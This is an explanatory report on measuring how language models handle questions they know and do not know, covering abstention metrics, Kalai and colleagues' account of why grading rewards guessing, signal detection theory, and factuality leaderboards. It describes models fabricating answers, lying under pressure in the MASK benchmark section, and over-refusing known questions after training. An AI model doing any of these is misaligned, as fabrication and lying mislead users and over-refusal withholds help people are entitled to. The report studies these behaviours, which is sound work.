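# Measuring whether language models act differently on questions they know and questions they do not

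## What it means for a model to know an answer, and what is being compared

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. If someone asks it a factual question without supplying documents or a search tool, the answer has to come from its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A great many facts can't be recovered from those numbers, though some can. Most tests of factual knowledge count only how many questions a model gets right. Newer measures also record whether, on the remaining questions, the model responds that it has no answer or makes one up.

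Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 hard questions from the company Artificial Analysis, ask for the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A model may give it. It may instead give a wrong figure, 28.0 say, in the same even tone. Or it may reply that it is not certain of the value without looking it up, which is an abstention: a response that gives no answer. (Jackson and colleagues also keep a grade for partly correct replies such as "25", which is accurate but not precise enough.)

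A second language model usually decides which of these happened by comparing the reply with a reference answer. It is harder to say what counts as abstention than the coke example suggests. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. One of its grading examples is a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. If a model correctly names Wout Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk also scored, though it isn't totally sure, the reply counts as incorrect despite the hedge. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) puts hedged replies in a separate category and credits them as restraint, so the two indexes can score the same reply differently.

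### The four cells

A grade records what the model did with a question, which is separate from whether the model could have answered it. Each question can be placed in a table according to these two facts.

| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Known question** | Useful answer | Over-refusal |
| **Unknown question** | Fabrication | Proper abstention |

A known question here is one the model answers correctly when it has to answer. An unknown question is one it cannot answer correctly even when it has to answer. Fabrication means giving a specific answer to an unknown question or to a question that has no answer.

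Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted the replies of Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, into these same cells. The original model almost never abstained, so nearly all its replies fell in the left-hand column. After the researchers trained it on its own known and unknown questions, up to 79% of test questions fell in the two desirable cells, though one common training method also made it decline questions it could have answered. The model is old, but this side effect shows why a rise in abstentions can't be counted as an improvement without checking the top row.

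The measurement compares the share of known questions that the model answers with the share of unknown questions that it answers. If a model answers 90% of known questions and 30% of unknown ones, whether it answers depends heavily on what it knows. If it answers 90% of both, its abstentions carry no information about which questions it knows, however many facts it has stored.

Several studies combine the two shares into one number. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) compare a model before and after training. Their over-conservativeness score is the share of previously correct questions on which the model now abstains. Their prudence score is, roughly, the same share for questions it had not answered correctly. They average the prudence score with one minus the over-conservativeness score. The "IDK score" in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) has the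 same form. For the invented model above, which answers 90% of known and 30% of unknown questions, such an average gives (90 + 70) / 2 = 80. A model that abstains at the same rate on known and unknown questions gets exactly 50, whatever that rate is, because abstaining more raises its score on unknown questions and lowers its score on known ones by the same amount.

Some measures, however, sort questions by whether they are answerable, not by whether the model knows the answer. The IDK score does this, as does the table of outcomes in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), where a human label marks the questions on which a model should abstain. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports an over-abstention rate on answerable queries. The coke question has an answer, so a model that doesn't know the figure and says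 so is counted as over-abstaining under an answerable/unanswerable label, even though it has done the right thing according to the four-cell table. The two ways of sorting nearly agree on easy questions but differ widely on hard ones, where a high "over-abstention" rate may be mostly good behaviour.

### Why a single run does not fill the table

Suppose a model responds to 1,000 questions with 400 correct answers, 300 wrong answers and 300 abstentions. If we provisionally count each correct answer as a known question and each wrong answer as an unknown one, we can classify the 700 questions it answered. We can't classify the other 300 this way, because an "I don't know" looks the same whether or not the model could have given the right answer. To compare how the model acts on known and unknown questions, we therefore have to estimate how many of those 300 it would have got right.

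| Abstentions the model would have got right | Share of known questions answered | Share of unknown questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 of 400 (100%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| 100 | 400 of 500 (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| 200 | 400 of 600 (67%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| 300 | 400 of 700 (57%) | 300 of 300 (100%) |

All four rows fit the same observed run. In the top row, the model abstains only on questions it doesn't know. In the bottom two, it answers unknown questions more readily than known ones, which is worse than abstaining at random. Its choices are no better than random if it would have answered about 171 of the 300 declined questions correctly, and worse if it would have answered more. That threshold is 57% because the model got 57% of the 700 questions it chose to answer right.

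Researchers have addressed this problem in three ways. The first is to ask the model the declined questions again and require an answer, as Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) do in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* The second is to ask each question many times and count how often the model answers correctly. The third is to use questions that nobody could answer, such as ones about invented people or places, so that every specific answer is a fabrication.

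### Five measures from three counts

Many published scores use only the three counts, without any such step. Five of these scores matter most, and nearly all of them go by several names in the literature. The values below are for the same invented run.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct / all questions | 400 / 1,000 = 40% | "overall correct" (Wei and colleagues) |
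| Hallucination rate | wrong / all responses that were not correct | 300 / 600 = 50% | the same name in Jackson and colleagues |
| Overall error rate | wrong / all questions | 300 / 1,000 = 30% | "incorrect" (Wei and colleagues) |
| Precision of answers | correct / questions answered | 400 / 700 = 57% | "correct given attempted" (Wei and colleagues); "reliable accuracy" (Wen and colleagues) |
| Net score | (correct − wrong) / all questions | 100 / 1,000 = +10 | "Omniscience Index" (Jackson and colleagues); "effective reliability" (Wen and colleagues) |

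If a benchmark grades some replies as partly correct, as AA-Omniscience does, those replies count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not in the numerator. This report gives the net score in points per hundred questions, so it ranges from −100 to +100, and an abstention scores zero.

The hallucination rate is the easiest of the five measures to misread, because it looks like the share of the model's answers that are false. In the example, that share is 43%, or 30% if abstentions are counted as responses. The hallucination rate is 50% because it is the share of wrong answers among the 600 questions the model did not get right. It is meant to estimate how often the model answers when it does not know, which is the bottom row of the four-cell table. But it puts all 300 abstentions in that row, including any questions the model could have answered. This is the assumption in the first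 line of the earlier table, the one most flattering to the model. The other four measures don't help, since the three counts are the same whether the model could have answered none of the 300 or all of them.

### What counts as knowing

If a model is asked the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks words, it may be right three times. It is then unclear whether the model knows the answer, though this report has so far treated every question as either known or unknown.

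Cheng and colleagues would say no, because their main test requires ten correct answers out of ten. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) is far laxer and counts one correct answer in fifty as latent knowledge. Pan and colleagues equate knowing with the ability to give the correct answer, which they test by looking at what the model answers when it isn't allowed to decline. Under that rule, the three-in-ten question would be known in some runs and unknown in others. The choice of rule changes the table even when the model stays the same, because a laxer rule counts more abstentions as over-refusals and fewer as proper.

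Whether a model answers correctly depends on the wording of the question as well as on chance. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) hold that nobody can verify from outside whether a model possesses a piece of knowledge. They count knowledge as accessible if the model gives the right answer after any change to the question's wording, the instructions or the sampling settings, provided that the change gives no hint. They tried 30 paraphrases per question and found that the labels stabilize after about ten. They point out that further attempts can move a question from inaccessible to accessible but never back. The number of questions left as "unknown" is therefore an upper limit on the number that are inaccessible.

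Even a very large number of attempts can miss an answer that a model may know. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones, and measures it in three small open models with a classifier trained on their internal activity. The questions cover relations that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a book's author. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. Whether this counts as knowledge is partly a matter of taste. For judging how a model acts, it seems safer to count only what it can produce, since a user cannot benefit from an answer the model never gives. This approach can also overstate what a model knows, because a forced answer may be right by luck, especially when a question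 has few possible answers.

### Fabrication, error and lying

Because knowledge comes in degrees, a model's wrong answers are not all alike. Some are fabrications, and others are errors, where the model gives a wrong answer to a question that it answers correctly under other conditions. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated the two by sampling six answers per question from three open models. They classed questions with six correct answers as known and those with none as unknown, and excluded the rest. They then tested whether the models still answered the known questions correctly when the prompt changed. Google's Gemma-2-9B had correctly named a solid with five flat faces as a pentahedron, but it answered "pentagon" when the question came after an instruction to be factual and precise and a different worked example.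 Across models and prompts, the models answered between 4% and 24% of the known questions incorrectly after such changes. The higher figures came from prompts to which the researchers had added false answers.

The distinction matters in practice because an error calls for a better prompt or a second try, while a fabrication calls for an outside source or an abstention. When Simhi and colleagues added a plain request for accurate answers regardless of any problems in the text, it corrected 9% to 51% of the errors, depending on model and prompt, but at most about 3% of the wrong answers to unknown questions. A hallucination rate counts errors and fabrications together. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, so readers can learn little from the word alone about what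 a study counted.

To lie is to contradict what one believes in order to make someone else accept the false statement. A person who misremembers a date has not lied, and a person who bluffs in a quiz has not lied about the date. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests models for lying under this definition. It first establishes what the model believes by asking a question neutrally several times. Scale Labs' public leaderboard page, *MASK*, gives the example of whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo. The model must give the same answer three times and then answer two related questions consistently. A separate prompt gives the model a reason to say something false on the same subject, such as a role in which the truth would be awkward. If its statement under that prompt contradicts the belief it stated earlier, the test counts this as a lie.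 Accuracy is scored separately, by whether the belief agrees with the facts.

A model can be wrong but honest if it keeps stating a false belief under pressure. Ren and colleagues list the share of lies for ten models from early 2025, ranging from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. In a wider set of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (rank correlation −0.60). Those models are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

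"Honesty" is ambiguous in this field because Yang and colleagues and Şenol and colleagues use it to mean admitting ignorance, which MASK does not test. If a model's answers to neutral prompts vary or conflict, MASK classifies the model as having no belief, so it cannot be scored as lying. This is the case when the model invents a new figure each time. If it consistently repeats the same false figure, MASK counts the figure as an inaccurate belief.

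## Why guessing pays, and how to separate judgement from caution

A model that gives a false birthday, whether it repeats the same one or makes up a new one each time, could instead say that it does not know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why models often answer anyway. Three researchers at OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech released the preprint in September 2025, and a version appeared in Nature in 2026. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

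Their explanation has a statistical part, about how models learn from text, and a part about incentives, which concerns how people grade them afterwards.

### How error-free text can still lead to errors

During pretraining, a model learns to imitate its training text, and the result is called a base model. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will produce errors even if every statement in that text is true.

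The proof is a reduction, which shows that one task is at least as hard as another. The easier task here is to judge statements. A judge sees a mixture, half of it true statements from the training text and half plausible false ones picked at random, and has to decide which are valid. Any language model can serve as a judge, because it gives each statement a probability. Kalai and colleagues count a statement as judged valid if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. For V valid statements, they show that

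error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

The formula follows from the two ways a model can misclassify a statement. If it wrongly accepts a false statement, it has given that statement a probability above 1/E, so it will sometimes write it. If it wrongly rejects a true statement, it has given that statement too little probability, and because probabilities must add up to one, the remainder has to go to other statements. Other rejected true statements can't absorb much of it when false statements far outnumber true ones, which is why V/E appears in the formula. Some could go to the statements the model accepts, but then the model would give those more probability than their frequency in the text warrants. The term δ measures this mismatch, a form of miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could improve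 its training score just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

So a base model makes errors wherever it is hard to tell right answers from wrong ones. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, compares this to labelling photographs of pets. A program can learn to label each photograph "cat" or "dog", but no program could learn to label it with the animal's birthday.

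How often a base model gets facts such as birthdays wrong depends on how many of them appear too rarely in its training text. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which takes the share of observations that have occurred exactly once as an estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. Their rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts.

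The exact theorem is weaker than the rule of thumb because it subtracts 2/364 for birthdays, δ again for miscalibration, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, which shrinks as the number of training examples N grows. With 100 million examples, the 20% becomes a floor of about 18%, less any miscalibration. With one million, it falls to about 8%, again less any miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated learner exists whose error rate is barely above the share of one-off facts, so for large N the floor is close to the best possible.

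The result applies to arbitrary facts, where one answer gives no clue to another. Many facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. A person's surname, for example, gives some clue to where they were born, and a model can use such clues to do better than the theorem allows for birthdays. Some errors also have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", though the question contains the word. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model for the task, since DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells out the word and counts correctly.

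None of this makes fabrication inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never make an error. But it would imitate ordinary text badly, and pretraining optimizes only for that imitation. In later training, known as post-training, developers can teach the model to abstain, even though that departs from imitating ordinary text.

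### Why accuracy favours the guesser

Abstaining can prevent fabrication, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still fabricate after post-training because tests reward guessing. When a test is scored by accuracy, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero. A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and a model that abstains has none. Answering therefore scores better on average than abstaining, however unsure the model is. A search tool doesn't change this, because the model still gains by guessing whenever the search turns up nothing useful.

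Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model marks replies on a scale from 1 to 10. They suspect that even there, an "I don't know" may score below a fair reply that contains a fabrication.

OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its models on SimpleQA. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

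| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Overall error rate | 26% | 75% |
| Hallucination rate | 33% | 99% |
| Precision of answers | 46% | 24% |
| Net score | −4 | −51 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Per hundred questions, o4-mini gains 2 points from extra right answers but gives 49 more wrong ones, so deducting just over 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the order.

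This is good evidence that accuracy can hide a large difference in behaviour, but much weaker evidence that accuracy-based tests cause models to guess. The two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to abstain, and OpenAI released both when accuracy dominated the leaderboards, yet the newer one abstained on half the questions. Kalai and colleagues establish that the incentive to guess exists, but how strongly it has shaped any particular model depends on what its developers trained it to do.

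### What a wrong answer should cost

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs p points. If a model has a chance c of being right, answering earns on average

c − p(1 − c)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when c is greater than p/(1 + p). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, the bar is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. A penalty of zero is ordinary accuracy grading, with a bar of zero. To set a chosen bar t, a tester can turn the formula round and deduct t/(1 − t). (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for a bar of 75%, which is a slip, as its own formula gives 3.)

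The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In 2024, Wei and colleagues discussed scoring SimpleQA with other penalties, such as 9. With that penalty, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its answers are right, and none of the models they tested scored above zero.

Wei and colleagues mainly reported a different summary, the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and precision on those answered. They credit Kalai with spotting a loophole in it: a model with a low score gains by guessing whenever it is at least half sure. The threshold is actually lower than that. The F-score equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number answered, so one more answer raises the expected score if its chance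 of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4, gained from any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right. For Claude 3 Haiku, with 8.2, a 4% chance was enough, so the weakest models had the most to gain from guessing.

The same calculation works for the other measures.

| Measure | Chance of being right above which an answer improves the measure |
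|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% |
| F-score | half the current F-score |
| Precision of answers | the current precision |
| Net score | 50% |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | 90% |
| Overall error rate | none: an answer never improves it |
| Hallucination rate | none: an answer never improves it |

The last row matters because several leaderboards report the hallucination rate prominently. A model that abstains on every question gets a hallucination rate of zero, the best possible value. But Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, said in a podcast quoted by IBM Think that a model that always says "I don't know" isn't very useful.

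Less obviously, even a correct answer can make the hallucination rate worse. In the invented run from the previous section, 300 of the 600 responses that were not correct were wrong answers, a rate of 50%. Suppose the model now answers 100 of the questions it had declined, and gets them all right. It still has 300 wrong answers, but only 500 responses are now not correct, so the rate rises to 60%. Answering another question therefore never improves the hallucination rate, however likely the answer is to be right.

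Using penalties means someone has to choose p. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film date, but Kalai and colleagues concede that basing the penalty on real harm would be impractical, because it would vary with the problem, the application and the user. They suggest instead that the question tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and state the deduction for a mistake. If the penalty is hidden, a model suited to a high penalty will do badly under a low one, and no model can be best under both unless it is always right. Stating the penalty lets one model adapt to each. A tester can then vary the confidence threshold and check whether the model's right and wrong answers change as they should, a property Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration.

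They also want developers to build these instructions into the benchmarks they already use, such as the programming test SWE-bench. They doubt that new hallucination tests would help much, arguing that a few tests that reward abstention can't outweigh the many that penalize it. That seems right as long as developers care most about the established scores, but it is a prediction about how companies will behave and can't be proved mathematically.

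### The precedent in human examinations

Examiners have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the contests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE tests. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, a simulation study of single-choice exams, cites a review that found 21 scoring methods, with scores ranging from −3 to +1 points per question.

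The study also repeats an old objection, that scores under a penalty may partly reflect a candidate's willingness to take risks and skill at taking tests. A student who half knows an answer has to decide whether to guess. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* reports from earlier research that two students who know equally much can get different marks because one is more cautious.

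*Evidence of gender bias in True-False-Abstain medical examinations* reports that in 15 exams, chosen for their large differences between men and women, women abstained 3% more and had 3% fewer correct answers, while the share of wrong answers did not differ significantly. The researchers inferred that abstention caused the gap in correct answers. This is plausible, but blind guessing on true/false questions should have given the men about as many extra wrong answers as right ones. Either the women withheld answers they mostly knew, or the groups differed in something besides caution. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* found no such bias under a scheme that gave credit for partial knowledge, so the effect seems to depend on the details of the marking.

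The objection applies to a language model even if it has nothing like a human attitude to risk, because developers can make it abstain more or less often, through training or a line of instructions, without changing what it knows. A single score then combines how well the model distinguishes known questions from unknown ones with how sure it has to be before it answers. To compare models properly, we need to measure the two separately.

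### Signal detection theory

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they studied people watching radar screens or listening for faint tones. An observer who reports a signal at the slightest hint will catch nearly every real one but also raise many false alarms. A more cautious observer will catch fewer signals and raise fewer false alarms. Neither the number of signals caught nor the number of false alarms is enough to show which observer is better at detecting signals. Signal detection theory therefore estimates an observer's ability and caution as two separate numbers.

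To apply it to language models, suppose each question produces some level of certainty in the model, which we can write as a single number. This can be any internal quantity that the choice to answer depends on, like a person's feeling of knowing. The numbers for unknown questions form a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 0, and those for known questions form a second bell curve centred further to the right. We choose the units so that each curve has a standard deviation of 1.

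The distance between the two centres is the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the model is no more certain about questions it knows than about ones it doesn't. If d′ is 3, the curves barely overlap. The model answers if its certainty is above a cut-off, called the criterion, and abstains otherwise. The share of known questions it answers is the area under the known curve to the right of the criterion, and the share of unknown questions it answers is the corresponding area under the unknown curve.

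The table shows three invented models. Each knows the answers to 400 of 1,000 questions. When it answers, it gets every known question right and every unknown question wrong.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cut-off | 0.75 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Known questions answered | 77% | 98% | 16% |
| Unknown questions answered | 23% | 69% | 7% |
| Gap between the two shares | 55 points | 29 points | 9 points |
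| Accuracy | 31% | 39% | 6% |
| Hallucination rate | 20% | 68% | 4% |
| Net score | +17 | −2 | +2 |

Model C fabricates least and has by far the lowest hallucination rate, but it is the worst at telling known from unknown questions. It abstains on nearly everything, including 84% of the questions it could have answered correctly. Model B has the highest accuracy because it answers nearly everything. The net score penalizes wrong answers and ranks A first, C second and B third, which places C above B even though B is much better at telling known from unknown questions.

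Models A and B discriminate equally well and differ only in where the cut-off lies. Yet the gap between the share of known questions they answer and the share of unknown questions they answer is 55 points for A and 29 for B. The averages that Yang and colleagues and others use, described in the previous section, also depend on the cut-off, because they equal 50 plus half of this gap. Model A gets 77 and Model B gets 64. When models discriminate equally well, the one with a cut-off nearer the middle scores higher on these averages.

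To calculate d′, we convert each share of questions answered into a distance between the cut-off and the centre of the corresponding bell curve, in standard deviations. Model A answers 77% of known questions, so its cut-off is 0.75 below the centre of the known curve. It answers 23% of unknown questions, so the cut-off is 0.75 above the centre of the unknown curve. The centres are therefore 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 apart. Model B's cut-off is 2.0 below the centre of the known curve and 0.5 below the centre of the unknown curve, so the centres are also 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 apart. The general formula is d′ = z(known questions answered) − z(unknown questions answered), where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations.

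d′ can also be read more intuitively as the chance that the model is more certain about a randomly chosen known question than about a randomly chosen unknown one. That chance is 86% when d′ is 1.5, 64% when d′ is 0.5, and 50% when d′ is 0. It does not depend on the cut-off.

The theory also shows how a penalty should affect a model's behaviour. The best cut-off for a penalty p is

d′/2 + ln(p × unknown questions / known questions) / d′

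For a model with a d′ of 1.5 that knows 400 of 1,000 questions, the best cut-off is about 1.0 when the penalty is 1. Model A's cut-off of 0.75 makes it slightly too ready to answer, but this lowers its net score by less than one point. If the penalty rises to 9, the best cut-off is about 2.5, and the model should answer only 16% of the questions it knows. Model C also answers 16% of the questions it knows, but because of poor judgement rather than a severe penalty. Only the share of unknown questions answered distinguishes the two cases, since it is under 1% for the model responding to the penalty and 7% for Model C.

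The best cut-off also depends on how hard the test is. If the model knows only 100 of the 1,000 questions, the best cut-off for a penalty of 1 rises from 1.0 to 2.2, because the model is more often wrong when it feels certain if it doesn't know most of the answers. A model with one fixed cut-off will therefore look reckless on a hard test and overcautious on an easy one.

### Where the theory can go wrong

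How well d′ separates sensitivity from criterion depends on how accurate the assumed curves are. Suppose the model's certainty varies more over known questions than over unknown ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, while the centres remain 1.5 apart. This could easily happen, since known questions range from capitals of large countries to facts the model barely recalls. The usual formula then gives a d′ of 1.25 with a cut-off of 0.75, but 0.83 with a cut-off of −0.5. The model's certainty carries the same information in both cases, but the model seems to discriminate worse when it is readier to answer. d′ was meant to keep readiness to answer from affecting the measure of discrimination in this way.

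A tester can't detect this problem from one pair of shares, because two unknowns can always be fitted to two numbers. The tester needs to test the same model at several cut-offs, for example by stating different penalties, as Kalai and colleagues propose, or by asking it to rate its confidence. A few research groups have fitted signal detection models to real systems in this way.

The theory also assumes that the cut-off stays the same across questions. Developers often train models to be more careful about some subjects, such as medicine, than about others. A model might have a d′ of 1.5 in both medicine and film, but a cut-off of 2.0 for medicine and −0.5 for film. If a tester pools equal numbers of questions on the two subjects, the model answers 64% of known questions and 36% of unknown ones, which gives a d′ of 0.73, about half the true value. Calculating d′ for each subject avoids this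 error, but the cut-off might also shift with the wording or length of a question, and those shifts are harder to spot.

d′ is also hard to estimate when a model answers almost every question or almost none. OpenAI's o4-mini abstained on about 1% of SimpleQA questions, so it answered close to 100% of both known and unknown ones. At such extreme rates, a handful of questions can change d′ a great deal, and if either share is exactly 0% or 100%, the formula gives no finite value. The model may have had a good internal sense of what it knew, but its answers don't provide enough evidence to tell.

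We can't calculate d′ for gpt-5-thinking-mini without the count missing from the previous section. The model abstained on 52 of every 100 questions, and d′ depends on how many of these it would have got right. If it would have got 2 right, which would match o4-mini's accuracy, d′ is about 1.8. If it would have got 8 right, d′ is about 0.95, and with 18 it is only about 0.3. OpenAI's figures are consistent with all three. They show that the newer model abstains far more often, which reflects its criterion, but not whether it is any better at judging when to abstain.

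## Leaderboards that count wrong answers and abstentions

OpenAI could report how often gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained because its benchmark SimpleQA grades abstentions separately. Wei and colleagues released SimpleQA in 2024 with the grades "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". Later leaderboards have kept these grades or added a fourth. A leaderboard's ranking depends on how its designers pick the questions, what they tell the model about abstaining, and which formula they apply to the count of each grade.

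### SimpleQA and its corrected version

Human annotators wrote SimpleQA's questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time. The annotator looked at four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. A second annotator then answered it independently, and Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed. A third annotator answered 1,000 of the surviving questions, and from the mismatches Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% were faulty. For one faulty question, reputable sources disagreed on when Richard Nixon retired from the naval reserve.

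With c correct answers, i wrong answers and n abstentions, the F-score from the previous section is

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

An abstention therefore lowers the score too, though by less than a mistake does.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found further faults in the benchmark. 119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a third of all answers were dates. The researchers cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled each other, questions with sources from publishers that restrict AI companies' use of their pages, and questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources.

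Of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, 145 (12%) were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. That is far more than the 3% Wei and colleagues estimated, but it doesn't refute their estimate, because Haas and colleagues had by then favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. Questions with faulty reference answers are especially likely to be among those.

They also revised the grading. They had a model grade the same replies ten times, then read the replies whose grades varied most. Several kinds of reply were on the border between answering and abstaining, such as saying that a TV show never gives the exact figure. Under Wei and colleagues' grading instructions, a reply that offers three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters is incorrect, even if one pair is right. Under the new instructions, it is "not attempted" unless the model settles on one pair. A model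 that often lists candidates this way will have a lower hallucination rate on the new version, even with the same replies.

The table shows four of the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested. They reported the accuracy, abstentions and F-score, and the other figures are calculated from those.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 51% | 19% | 28% |
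| Abstentions | 1% | 5% | 65% | 3% |
| Overall error rate | 44% | 44% | 16% | 69% |
| F-score | 55.6 | 52.3 | 28.3 | 28.2 |
| Net score | +12 | +7 | +3 | −41 |
| Hallucination rate | 98% | 89% | 20% | 96% |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have nearly the same F-score, but Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers, and their net scores differ by 44 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on both measures but has the highest hallucination rate of the four models, because it almost never abstained on the 45% of questions it did not get right.

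Filtering questions by difficulty may also affect the ranking. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to filter the questions. Three models, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored significantly lower on the new set than on the original. Selecting questions that a model or a closely related one got wrong seems to lower that model's score. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because the newer Gemini models did not drop significantly.

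Another successor is FACTS Parametric, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). It is also a closed-book test, in which models answer without documents or search. Its 2,104 questions cover subjects that users care about and have answers that appear in Wikipedia. Its designers selected questions that were difficult for a group of open models. They keep half of the set private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

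### How Artificial Analysis makes and asks its questions

SimpleQA is mostly trivia, and people had to write every question. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tried to avoid both limitations when it released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues chose 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Together these domains account for 44% of US wages.

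An automated system running on OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the questions. It takes facts from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, and drafts questions with short, exact answers. It then revises or discards the unsuitable ones. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases could fit, so the revised question specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The system discarded a question about the date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because answering it requires knowing one particular document rather than Python.

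Jackson and colleagues also tried each question on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult, but they don't state how many models had to fail. They acknowledge that relying on GPT-5 could favour OpenAI's models if the wording suits them. All the questions are in English, and many sources come from English-speaking countries.

During the test, a model has no tools and receives only the topic, a short instruction and the question. The instruction is to give just the answer, but if the model doesn't know or needs more information, "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

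Jackson and colleagues describe this as telling the model to answer only if it is confident. But the wording doesn't specify how confident or mention the deduction for a wrong answer. A developer could reasonably train a model to answer only when it is 90% sure, even though answering raises the expected net score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from how they interpret the word "better". Stating the penalty in the instruction, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, would remove this ambiguity.

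Another model, originally Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives, including GPT-5. In one of their examples for the grader, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the correct answer is Carl Ginet. If a model replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grade is "not attempted".

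The line between correct and partly correct is less clear. If the reference answer is "100 million", "100.2 million" counts as correct because it rounds to the same figure. But in another example, "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference answer is "28 million". Version numbers get no partial credit, so "1.5" is incorrect if the reference is "1.5.0".

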